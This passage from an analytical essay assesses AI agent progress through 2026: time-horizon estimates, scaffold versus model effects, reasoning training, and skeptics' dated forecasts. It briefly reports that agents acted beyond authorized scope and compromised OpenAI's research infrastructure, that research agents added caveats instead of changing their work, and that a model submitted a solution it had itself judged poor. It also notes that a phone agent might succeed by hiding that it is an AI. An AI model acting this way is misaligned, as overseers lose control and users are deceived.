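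Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data imply, to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for errors in the agents' tools. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the difference between the two companies may mean little.

Success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, so agents can finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks and yet be 80% reliable only up to a quarter of an hour. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a β of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The close match with Naam's number is partly luck, since he had more data and adjusted it, but the calculation shows that his figure is plausible.

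When the curve is this shallow, small changes in the success rates shift the 80% horizon a lot. If a tenth of the requests were impossible for anyone, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at about 26 minutes. Naam's adjustments are reasonable in principle, but the result depends heavily on their size.

Naam compared his figures with horizons that forecasters estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. As a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. These estimates are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. Some of that gap comes from extrapolating beyond the models METR has measured. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

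Much of the remaining gap between Naam's figure and the Mythos measurement may come from how each side counts human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A job that METR counts as 2 hours 40 minutes could then appear in a company's logs as 16 minutes. At the full factor of ten, the gap would almost disappear. This explanation works only if OpenAI's estimates are for an expert. If the classifier estimates how long an ordinary programmer would take, most of the gap is real.

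Naam's second finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A constant difference in how people count time cannot explain this either, because it would leave the doubling time unchanged. A change in what researchers delegated could explain the slower growth, as it could explain some of the rise in the success rates.

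Agents may also speed up research without being reliable, because researchers who supervise several agents can discard the failures and keep what works. METR recently investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that speeds up the development of its successors).

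METR's estimate does not refute Naam, because it measures progress on the same kind of benchmark index that he distrusts. Anthropic also withheld some of the evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending seems to explain much of the faster progress. METR may be right that the agents speed up research, and Naam may also be right about how large a job a researcher can hand over and expect back finished. His figures count most against the popular view that METR's horizons apply to any kind of work.

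### People who make the agent's calls

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can telephone American businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes Reuters' report that Meta was testing a "human concierge" in September 2026. For half of Meta's employees, a trained contractor could make a call that Muse could not complete. A vice-president wrote internally that the contractors had succeeded on 95% to 98% of calls, and that Muse alone had done worse. The report does not give Muse's own success rate.

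Some of these failures have little to do with the agent's competence. One employee said an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognized an AI caller. Better planning or memory would not fix that, although an agent that sounded more human might get further if it hid that it was an AI. Meta's spokesman said feedback from employees had been overwhelmingly positive and that the company would release the feature only when it was ready and with proper disclosures. Some employees worried that contractors would see private information.

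Google's Duplex, an earlier system that booked restaurant tables by phone, also relied on people. In 2019 a person began about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the others, so people took part in roughly 36% of calls. Duplex handled only a few narrow kinds of call. Seven years later Meta was still using people as a fallback, though for a much wider range of errands.

### What tests and logs leave out

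The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that involve dealing with people, so it would never include a business hanging up on an agent. Logs of real work include such cases, along with vague requests, broken tools and the help people give along the way. They also record harm that a test may not score. In 2026 capable agents sometimes acted outside the scope people had authorized, as when they compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Predictions of incompetence did not cover this kind of failure.

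Logs also show how much work people are willing to give agents. In May 2026, more than 70% of the users of OpenAI's Codex gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. This figure is evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how many of those tasks succeeded.

Logs are a limited record because people choose what goes into them. A researcher who has learned that an agent writes bad code for running models may stop asking for it, and those failures then no longer appear in the logs. Animators who have never found an agent useful do not appear either. A test gives every model the same jobs, including ones that no sensible user would delegate yet, so it can show how much of a profession's work agents still cannot do. Outsiders can also use a test to compare companies, which they cannot do with OpenAI's and Google's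 private records.

But the tasks in these tests are tidier than the jobs they come from. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index, and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that even very high scores would not show that agents could take over a whole profession. Someone still has to work out what the client wants and write the brief.

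An organization can reduce both problems by testing agents on its own work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. Epoch AI did this with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart concluded that AI could "not yet" do Epoch's jobs. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average partial-credit score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

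According to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team that includes Rabanser asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for the papers' main questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers raised objections, they added caveats to the text but did not change the research. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two projects are too few to give a success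 rate. But the agents' records show that they abandoned good ideas too early and kept poor ones, which an automatic checker's score would not have explained.

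## Whether the model or the scaffold made the difference

Agents in 2026 can do much that agents in 2023 could not, but developers improved both the models and the scaffolds in the meantime. Kambhampati and LeCun blamed the model, so a gain that came only from better software around it would leave their claims largely intact. The most useful comparisons change only the model or only the scaffold.

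### Newer models in the same scaffold

Planning tests without tools come closest to testing the model by itself. GPT-5 solved ten times as many of these problems as GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training. The two models probably differ in other ways too, such as size and training data, so reasoning training may not account for the whole gain. Apple removed most of those differences by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and found that reasoning helped mainly on medium-sized puzzles. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that prompting ordinary models to work step by step did little for their planning.

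SWE-bench is a well-known test of agents with tools, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real program and hidden tests check the repair. To compare models directly, SWE-bench's maintainers run them all in mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold whose only tool is the command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that in this scaffold Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, fixed 76.8%. Some of that gain may come from memory, since Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that it became hard to rule out that models had seen the older problems in training. Both models were also released after reasoning training was introduced, so the comparison cannot show how much its introduction improved results.

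### How reasoning training could teach recovery

Reasoning training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so a model can learn to backtrack without being shown how. If attempts in which the model checks its work and starts over succeed more often, it will check and start over more often.

Suppose a model's first approach works 30% of the time, and in 5% of its attempts it checks the result and tries once more if the result is wrong. If the check is reliable and the second approach is as good as the first, those attempts succeed 51% of the time. They make up about 8% of all successes, so a model trained to copy its own successes will check its results more often in the next round. After ten rounds, more than 90% of its attempts would include the check. If none had included it at the start, none would include it after training.

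Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) report this dependence on the starting point in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player might try 25 + 30 − 3 × 4, get 43, and go back to find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did.

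Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama worked examples that contained backtracking, and after the same training it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers were just as effective. Filler text of the same length did not help, so the improvement came from the backtracking, not the added length. When the examples contained several habits, the training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened others, such as working backwards from the target.

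Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, explain mathematically why imitation alone falls short. They treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. A model trained only on perfect shortest paths never sees a dead end, so it does not learn to leave one efficiently. A model rewarded only for reaching the goal learns to do so, and it needs exponentially less computation to solve new problems. Wei and Kim also show that another model can learn to backtrack by copying the rewarded model's written reasoning. Their theorem describes an idealized setting, but it agrees with what Gandhi and colleagues found.

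Kambhampati and colleagues allowed for something like this in 2024, when they wrote that there was no reason to trust a model's criticism of its own work unless developers also trained it on "corrections data". Reasoning training produces such data as a by-product.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the skill is new. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a rival hypothesis, that reinforcement learning only strengthens abilities a model already had. Its supporters point out that models without this training, given many attempts, solve at least as many problems as trained ones. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports a middle position. It identified a pattern of internal activity in an ordinary model that, when amplified in the model's reasoning-trained version, made that version backtrack. Amplifying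 the pattern in the ordinary model did not cause backtracking, so the training had apparently put an existing part of the model to a new use. Under either account, the training helps an agent that gets only one attempt at a job.

The account explains gains on puzzles better than gains on office work. In Countdown, a model can check its answer with arithmetic and start over without penalty. Office work often provides no such check, and the agents on OSWorld 2.0 put little effort into repairing mistakes even though their developers had trained them to reason. Gandhi and colleagues also used very small models, and the leading companies do not publish comparable experiments on their own models.

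### The same model in different scaffolds

In 2024, a better scaffold could raise a model's programming score by almost two-thirds. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 SWE-bench problems. It solved 11.0% with an ordinary command line and a worked example, and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models. That interface showed files 100 lines at a time, shortened old output and rejected edits that contained certain errors, such as invalid syntax.

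Small design choices mattered a good deal. Showing whole files cut the score to 12.7%. A search tool that displayed one result at a time cut it to 12.0%, worse than having no search tool (15.7%), because the model looked through every result. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points overstates the interface's effect, because the command-line agent in that comparison had no worked example.

Better models have made much of this work unnecessary. SWE-agent's developers, who also built mini-SWE-agent, wrote about a year later that "a lot of this is not needed at all".

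METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether METR's plain scaffolds were holding models back. It compares Claude Code and Codex with METR's scaffolds, using the same model in each comparison. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random redraws of its data. In 50.7% of the redraws, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

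Codex and Claude Code may have done no better because the companies design them for a person who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. Quadrupling its token budget barely changed its time horizon. METR's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for either scaffold.

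Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for larger differences.

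On general assistant work the effect can be much larger. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a 28-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's middle level. The gap falls to 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Contrary to Starace's prediction, stronger models did not generally depend less on their scaffolds. The weakest scaffold also had different web tools, and Starace turned reasoning off for every model. The two better scaffolds made the model write a plan first, which it might have done unprompted with reasoning on.

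Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points in the same standard scaffold. Moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. They also cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

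These cases come mostly from other people's leaderboards, and a collection of striking cases will overstate the typical gap. A bad scaffold can ruin a good model, so the 34% is little guide to how much a good scaffold adds. Small samples are also a problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a τ-bench test, but that was four tasks out of 15, and chance variation between runs was about half as large. The argument is useful for choosing between two current products, but less so for understanding how agents improved between 2023 and 2026, because Zhang and colleagues exclude comparisons between models of very different strength.

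### What the scaffold lets a model remember

Zhang and colleagues also make the simpler point that the scaffold determines what information a model receives. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has a standard scaffold that keeps only the notes a model chooses to write and discards the private reasoning behind each move.

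OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing this for GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of deleting its oldest part. Together they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a larger effect for a newer model. The Provider Adapter in the table is a scaffold that uses OpenAI's methods of managing context.

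| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results without and with the adapter, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort the adapter added 36 points, and with no reasoning it added more than 61. A model that does no reasoning should have little reasoning to retain, so the gain with no reasoning presumably came mostly from how the adapter handled the history.

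TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing only the model made a large difference.

There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the model and the scaffold, because the effect of each depends on the other. Starting from Sol's 7.8%, changing the model first adds 55 points and changing the scaffold then adds 37. If changing the scaffold first added 25 points, as it did for Sol on the public games, changing the model would then add about 67.

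The adapter preserved what Astra had already worked out and gave it no hints about the games. This suggests that some reported planning failures are partly memory failures caused by the scaffold. The sliding-tile experiment had the same weakness because every move was a new request. ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should succeed even under those conditions. Memory matters less on some tasks. MAKER, for example, solved its long puzzle while deliberately withholding the history.

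### Plans that an outside checker must approve

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal gives the scaffold a larger role. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of checkers tests it. If a checker rejects the plan, the scaffold sends feedback to the model, which tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one error or a full list of errors. For the Lisbon trip, one checker might add up the prices and another compare the dates with the request. Language models may judge style, but Kambhampati and colleagues require checkers of correctness to be sound, meaning that they never approve a wrong plan.

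In their tests with VAL, the validator that Corrêa and colleagues also used, the loop raised success on block-stacking problems from about 35% for GPT-4 alone to 82% within 15 rounds. On the disguised version of the problems, it reached only about 10%. The loop can succeed only if the model eventually proposes a correct plan. If each proposal had had an independent 35% chance of being right, 15 rounds would have solved nearly every block problem, so the failures must have clustered on problems that were too hard for the model. When the loop fails, though, the user receives no plan and knows that it failed, whereas a model alone will often return a wrong plan.

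When a model paired with a checker succeeds, that neither refutes nor confirms the claim that the model alone cannot plan. If the checker only raised objections, the model wrote the successful plan but lacked a way to recognize that it was correct. Some LLM-Modulo checkers can also suggest parts of a plan, and when they do, they deserve part of the credit. To test the claim, researchers have to make the model plan without feedback from a checker, as Corrêa and colleagues did.

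Programming agents are harder to classify. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests among their checkers, so an agent that repairs its code until the tests pass is following their advice. Dan and colleagues found that running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly twice the odds of success. But almost every working agent gets some feedback from its environment, so if all feedback counted as an outside checker, almost no agent's success could count against the claim.

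A fairer rule would assign credit according to who supplied the check. Carlini's compiler agents relied on test suites that people had written, so much of the credit for catching errors belongs to the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, another scaffold let Astra run code, but the model devised its own checks, writing programs to search mazes and to compare its predictions with what the game showed. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model may also help write a checker, but the checker relies on a model of the task that a human expert approves.

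### Gains with more than one cause

The improvement on planning problems without tools came from the model, most likely because of reasoning training. The scaffold accounts for MAKER's million correct moves and most of the 2024 gain from SWE-agent's interface, but most of the later progress in mini-SWE-agent came from newer models.

Several other gains, such as those in Anthropic's office shop and on the Remote Labor Index, came when the model and the scaffold changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to run the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, at the same cost.

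Even that design is becoming harder to interpret, because companies now train models for particular scaffolds. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and summarized histories, the two features missing from ARC Prize's standard scaffold. METR notes that the makers of Codex and Claude Code optimize these products for their own models, and on ShellBench, Astra was far more consistent in Codex than in Claude Code. A neutral scaffold lacks the product's tools and differs from the conditions such a model was trained in, so a low score there may partly reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the scaffold.

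## The critics' dated forecasts

Defenders of a general claim about what language models cannot do can answer contrary evidence by arguing that whatever succeeded was a different kind of system. That argument is harder to make for a forecast with a date. Marcus, Patel, Karpathy and the roboticist Rodney Brooks have all made dated skeptical forecasts, but an outsider could check only a few of them without asking the forecaster what he meant.

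### Marcus on 2025

On 1 January 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, grouped into high, medium and low confidence. One of the 17 high-confidence predictions was that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", with a possible exception for "very narrow use cases". He gave no probability and did not say how often an agent would have to succeed to count as reliable.

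With five months of the year left, Marcus judged that the big companies had all released agents and that none he knew of was reliable, except maybe in narrow uses. Some of his evidence was anecdotal, such as a usually enthusiastic commentator asking online whether anyone had found a use for ChatGPT Agent. He also had more solid evidence. The company Penrose had tested models on tracking an account balance over a year of real transactions, and their errors tended to compound. In a large security exercise, 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the most secure agent. If attacks succeed independently, a hundred attacks on such an agent would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once.

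In August, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* (Goldman, 2025) reported in Fortune that industry researchers, like Marcus, thought agents had a long way to go. Measurements from that autumn also support his view. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, and Opus 4.5 was 80% reliable only on software tasks of up to about half an hour.

Marcus's forecast is hardest to judge for programming. Looking back on 2025, Newport wrote that no other kind of work had gained an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex. If programming is a very narrow use, Marcus's exception covers it. If it isn't, the forecast was right only if coding agents were unreliable that year, and he had set no standard for reliability. The forecast had some substance, since it contradicted the company heads who were promising that agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the exception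 and the missing standard left him very little chance of being wrong.

At the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one about agents. He should have expected about 16 to be correct if "high confidence" meant 95%, and 13 or 14 if it meant 80%. The count gives the forecast about agents the same weight as a forecast that copyright lawsuits would continue.

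The list also included Marcus's better-defined prediction that, by the end of 2025, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He later reported that none had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". It was still somewhat unclear what counted as solving a task, but this didn't affect the result.

His list for 2026 was mostly about other things, including household robots, the AI investment bubble and a political backlash. He ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. He also predicted that he would be less accurate than the year before, because the field had become more realistic and more open to new approaches. His main dated claim about agents is still the one from early 2025, that reliable ones would probably not arrive this decade outside narrow uses. The decade has about three years left, and the exception for narrow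 uses could again make the forecast count as correct.

In November 2025 Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, also ruled out AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, now agreed that AGI would probably not come this decade. A year later *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Marcus's forecast is still open, but he can no longer cite Kokotajlo in support.

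### Patel's tax return

Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle all of his small firm's taxes, from collecting receipts to filing the form, as well as a capable manager could in a week. This is the most precise of the critics' forecasts about agents because it specifies the job, the standard and the final step. It is unclear whether "by 2028" means the beginning or the end of that year, and whether one good return would be enough to fulfill the forecast.

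Patel based his date on an analogy. He thought computer use in 2025 was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, and that an agent able to prepare a small firm's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years from June 2025 is mid-2029, so his date is slightly earlier than the analogy implies.

Patel made his forecast at even odds, so a single outcome cannot do much to discredit it. He would look badly wrong only if agents had managed the job in 2026, or if they fail to manage it until well into the 2030s. His bet against Douglas and Bricken, the Anthropic researchers who expected dependable computer use by the end of 2026, is a better test because he took a side. With a few weeks left, the best agents finish fewer than half of the long desktop jobs in OSWorld 2.0, so he will very probably win. He also expected impressive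 demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle an involved, week-long computer project from start to finish. His prediction that no agent would manage such a project has another year to run.

He gave a later date, 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor does. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and found that the models did "5/10" work and did not improve. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. Summarizing a long session did not solve the problem. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked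 out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel's readers disagreed with him more about when AI would learn on the job than about when it could do taxes. One commenter, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, expected something roughly equal to the tax job in early 2028, close to Patel's date. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

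Patel said that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. This prediction will probably never be tested, because progress has not stopped.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that a job involves a hundred such small judgments a day, and that nobody would build a training programme for each one.

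By October 2026 he had moved his forecasts much earlier. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him telling the economist Tyler Cowen that "we're a couple years away" from systems that match people "across all cognitive domains". Such systems would have to learn on the job, which he had previously forecast for 2032, so the remark implies that he now expected this around 2028. The following month Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed him among those who revised their forecasts after METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's work.

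### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy forecast that agents would take a decade, but he did little calculation to get there. According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said that he had about 15 years' experience of predictions in the field, averaged things out, and it felt like a decade. Zvi thought ten years seemed like an eternity for working agents, but found the figure less strange if Karpathy's standard for an agent was so high that it amounted to AGI.

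In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says Karpathy completely reversed his view of agents, calling them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. Karpathy's opinion of coding agents had certainly risen a lot, though he was already using them every day in October. The later remark was about programming, while his forecast of a decade was for something like an intern that a firm could hire for any office job.

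Karpathy's forecast about the intern runs to about 2035 and has no agreed test, so no one can say yet that it has failed. If agents became ordinary office staff in 2028, he would clearly have been too slow. If they arrived in 2032, his supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had moved their AGI dates later during 2025, but opinion had begun to shift back toward earlier dates before he published it. A critic's change of mind in either direction is weak evidence when the whole field is moving the same way.

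### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the easiest of the four to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050. He labels each event "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". He keeps the original wording and dates and adds comments beside them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the forecasts held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought them gloomy in 2018.

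Very few of Brooks's dated forecasts concern language-model agents. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. The date was right, but his scorecard also describes language models as built on deep neural networks, so they are hardly beyond deep learning. Another prediction, still open, is closer to Patel's worry about learning. Brooks expects that no AI system before 2030 will have an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse", in which no day simply repeats another. Scaffolds that keep notes between sessions already come close to meeting the second part of that description, but nobody has said how to judge whether an office agent is at the level of a mouse.

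In early 2025 he added five predictions that run through 2035. In the one on language models, he predicted that developers would surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in" and that companies would compete over those mechanisms. He also thought that models able to explain which data led to an answer would be the key to sensible products, and he cited the links in Google Gemini's answers as an early sign. Users can check a claim by following a link, but the link doesn't identify the training data that produced the claim.

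The boxing mechanisms are largely what other writers call scaffolds, and the prediction fits Anthropic's shop, which did better when Claudius had to look up prices before quoting them. Brooks also wrote that boxing improves models and that more training doesn't necessarily do so. Planning without tools is evidence against the claim about training, because reasoning training made a large difference there without any boxing. When Brooks first used ChatGPT for programming, it invented functions that did not exist in Apple's software, and it admitted this only when he asked for the documentation. By 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants, a field he called important but narrow.

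In the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared seven predictions settled before their dates and left 19 open. None of the seven is about software agents. He admitted that one, on regular suborbital tourist flights, had been too optimistic. Most of the others were "no earlier than" forecasts, which fail only if the event happens before the given date. They count as right even if the event never happens, so a forecaster who doubts everything will do well with this format.

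Brooks also has a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. He argues that Waymo's taxis belong there because people can direct them remotely when they get stuck. Telephone agents raise the same problem, since Meta tested Muse with contractors who could take over calls it could not complete. A forecaster who decides alone what belongs in such a category can excuse almost any miss. Brooks has so far used it with some restraint. When he judged his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made the forecast easier to prove wrong.

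### Lists of failures

Marcus's forecasts grew out of his long habit of collecting questions that the newest model gets wrong. In January 2020 he published easy questions that GPT-2 failed, and took the failures as a sign that it was time to invest in other approaches. GPT-3 could answer most of them, so he listed 15 that it failed, and GPT-4 could answer most of those. In early 2025 he asked ChatGPT for a table of US states, and some were missing. He had used GPT-4o, the model in the free version. The reasoning model o1, which cost $20 a month, listed all 50.

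This record suggests that a list of current failures is a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of only failures includes some that happened by bad luck. By ShellBench's figures, GPT-6 Astra would pass about 23% of the errands it failed on one attempt if the same model were run again. Developers may also train on examples that a well-known critic has published.

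The fullest argument about these lists took place in 2022 between Marcus and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had predicted that developers would soon fix the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and cited newer models' better results on Marcus's lists as evidence. Marcus replied that the chance of a right answer to a given question had gone up, but only because newer models had seen more word sequences. He said the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained, and that he and Ernest Davis could still break the models easily. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

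Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win. He thought the failures showed only how far the models had got. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while a rough guess for the human brain is 100 trillion. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, so he could not see how Marcus knew the improvement would stop short of human ability. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right where GPT-3 had got 63%. If the errors proved that GPT-3 had no model of the world, the child would seem to lack one too.

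Patel later defended one kind of goalpost-moving. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that his old test had been too narrow. That inference is reasonable, and Marcus could make the same one about his old questions, but it means that passing them was never good evidence of what he was really claiming.

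### Evidence that would separate the two views

The bet could not settle the disagreement because even a much better model would have lost it. If two people tried 300 questions in a day, a model that fails 40% of them would give 120 failures, and one that fails 5% would give 15, as many as are on Marcus's second list. Counting the questions tried as well as the failures found would make the exercise informative. Failures should stay about as easy to find in each new generation if Marcus is right that the weakness remains, and become steadily rarer if Alexander is right.

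The questions should also be new, and not chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. Planning research comes closest to this, since Corrêa and colleagues generated fresh problems and then hid the meaningful names. With the names hidden, GPT-4.1 lost its entire score, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 41%, GPT-5 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. The evidence on planning favours Alexander, because a weakness that new examples merely cover up should not shrink like this on problems nobody had seen.

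The record is more mixed for agents on real jobs. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such records and forecasts based on benchmarks is growing, as one would expect if training improved agents on tasks that developers can check more than on other tasks. The logs can't settle this, because researchers change what they delegate. Epoch AI's trial of agents on its own staff's work could help if Epoch repeated it with each generation of models on new tasks of the same kind.

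The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what components the system may include. In 2025 Marcus wrote that he could not see agents working out without neurosymbolic AI, which he describes as a hybrid of neural networks and classical approaches. An agent that writes and runs a Python program could qualify as such a hybrid. If it does, Marcus can count a successful coding agent as support for his view, while Alexander can point out that the model inside it is still a neural network trained on data.

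Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old child on such questions as a possible standard. He gave a 97% chance that a model would be significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission", which makes his opponent the judge.

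## The optimists' forecasts as a comparison

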